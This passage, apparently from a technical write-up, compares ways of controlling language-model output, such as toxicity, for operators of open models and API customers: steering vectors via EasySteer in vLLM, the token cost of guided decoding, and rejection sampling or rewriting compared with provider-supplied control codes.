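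People who run an open model can use every method in the table except training with codes from the start, which also requires a pretraining corpus and budget. Steering software has become easier to use. *EasySteer* (2025) adds steering vectors to vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, without large changes to the model's own code. A company could offer such vectors to its customers as a setting, but customers can't install them on the company's servers themselves.

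Guided decoding through a provider's interface can be expensive. The customer's program has to choose each token itself, so a 200-token response takes 200 requests. With a 1,000-token prompt, these requests contain about 220,000 input tokens, compared with 1,000 if the provider generates the whole response in one request. A provider that stores the earlier computation can avoid most of the repeated work, but each token still requires a round trip to the server.

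Customers who receive only text can't achieve any of the low values of s in the break-even table. They pay for complete extra responses if they reject samples, or for a second model if they rewrite them. A code supplied by the provider would add only one token, but they would have to accept the provider's definition of toxicity.
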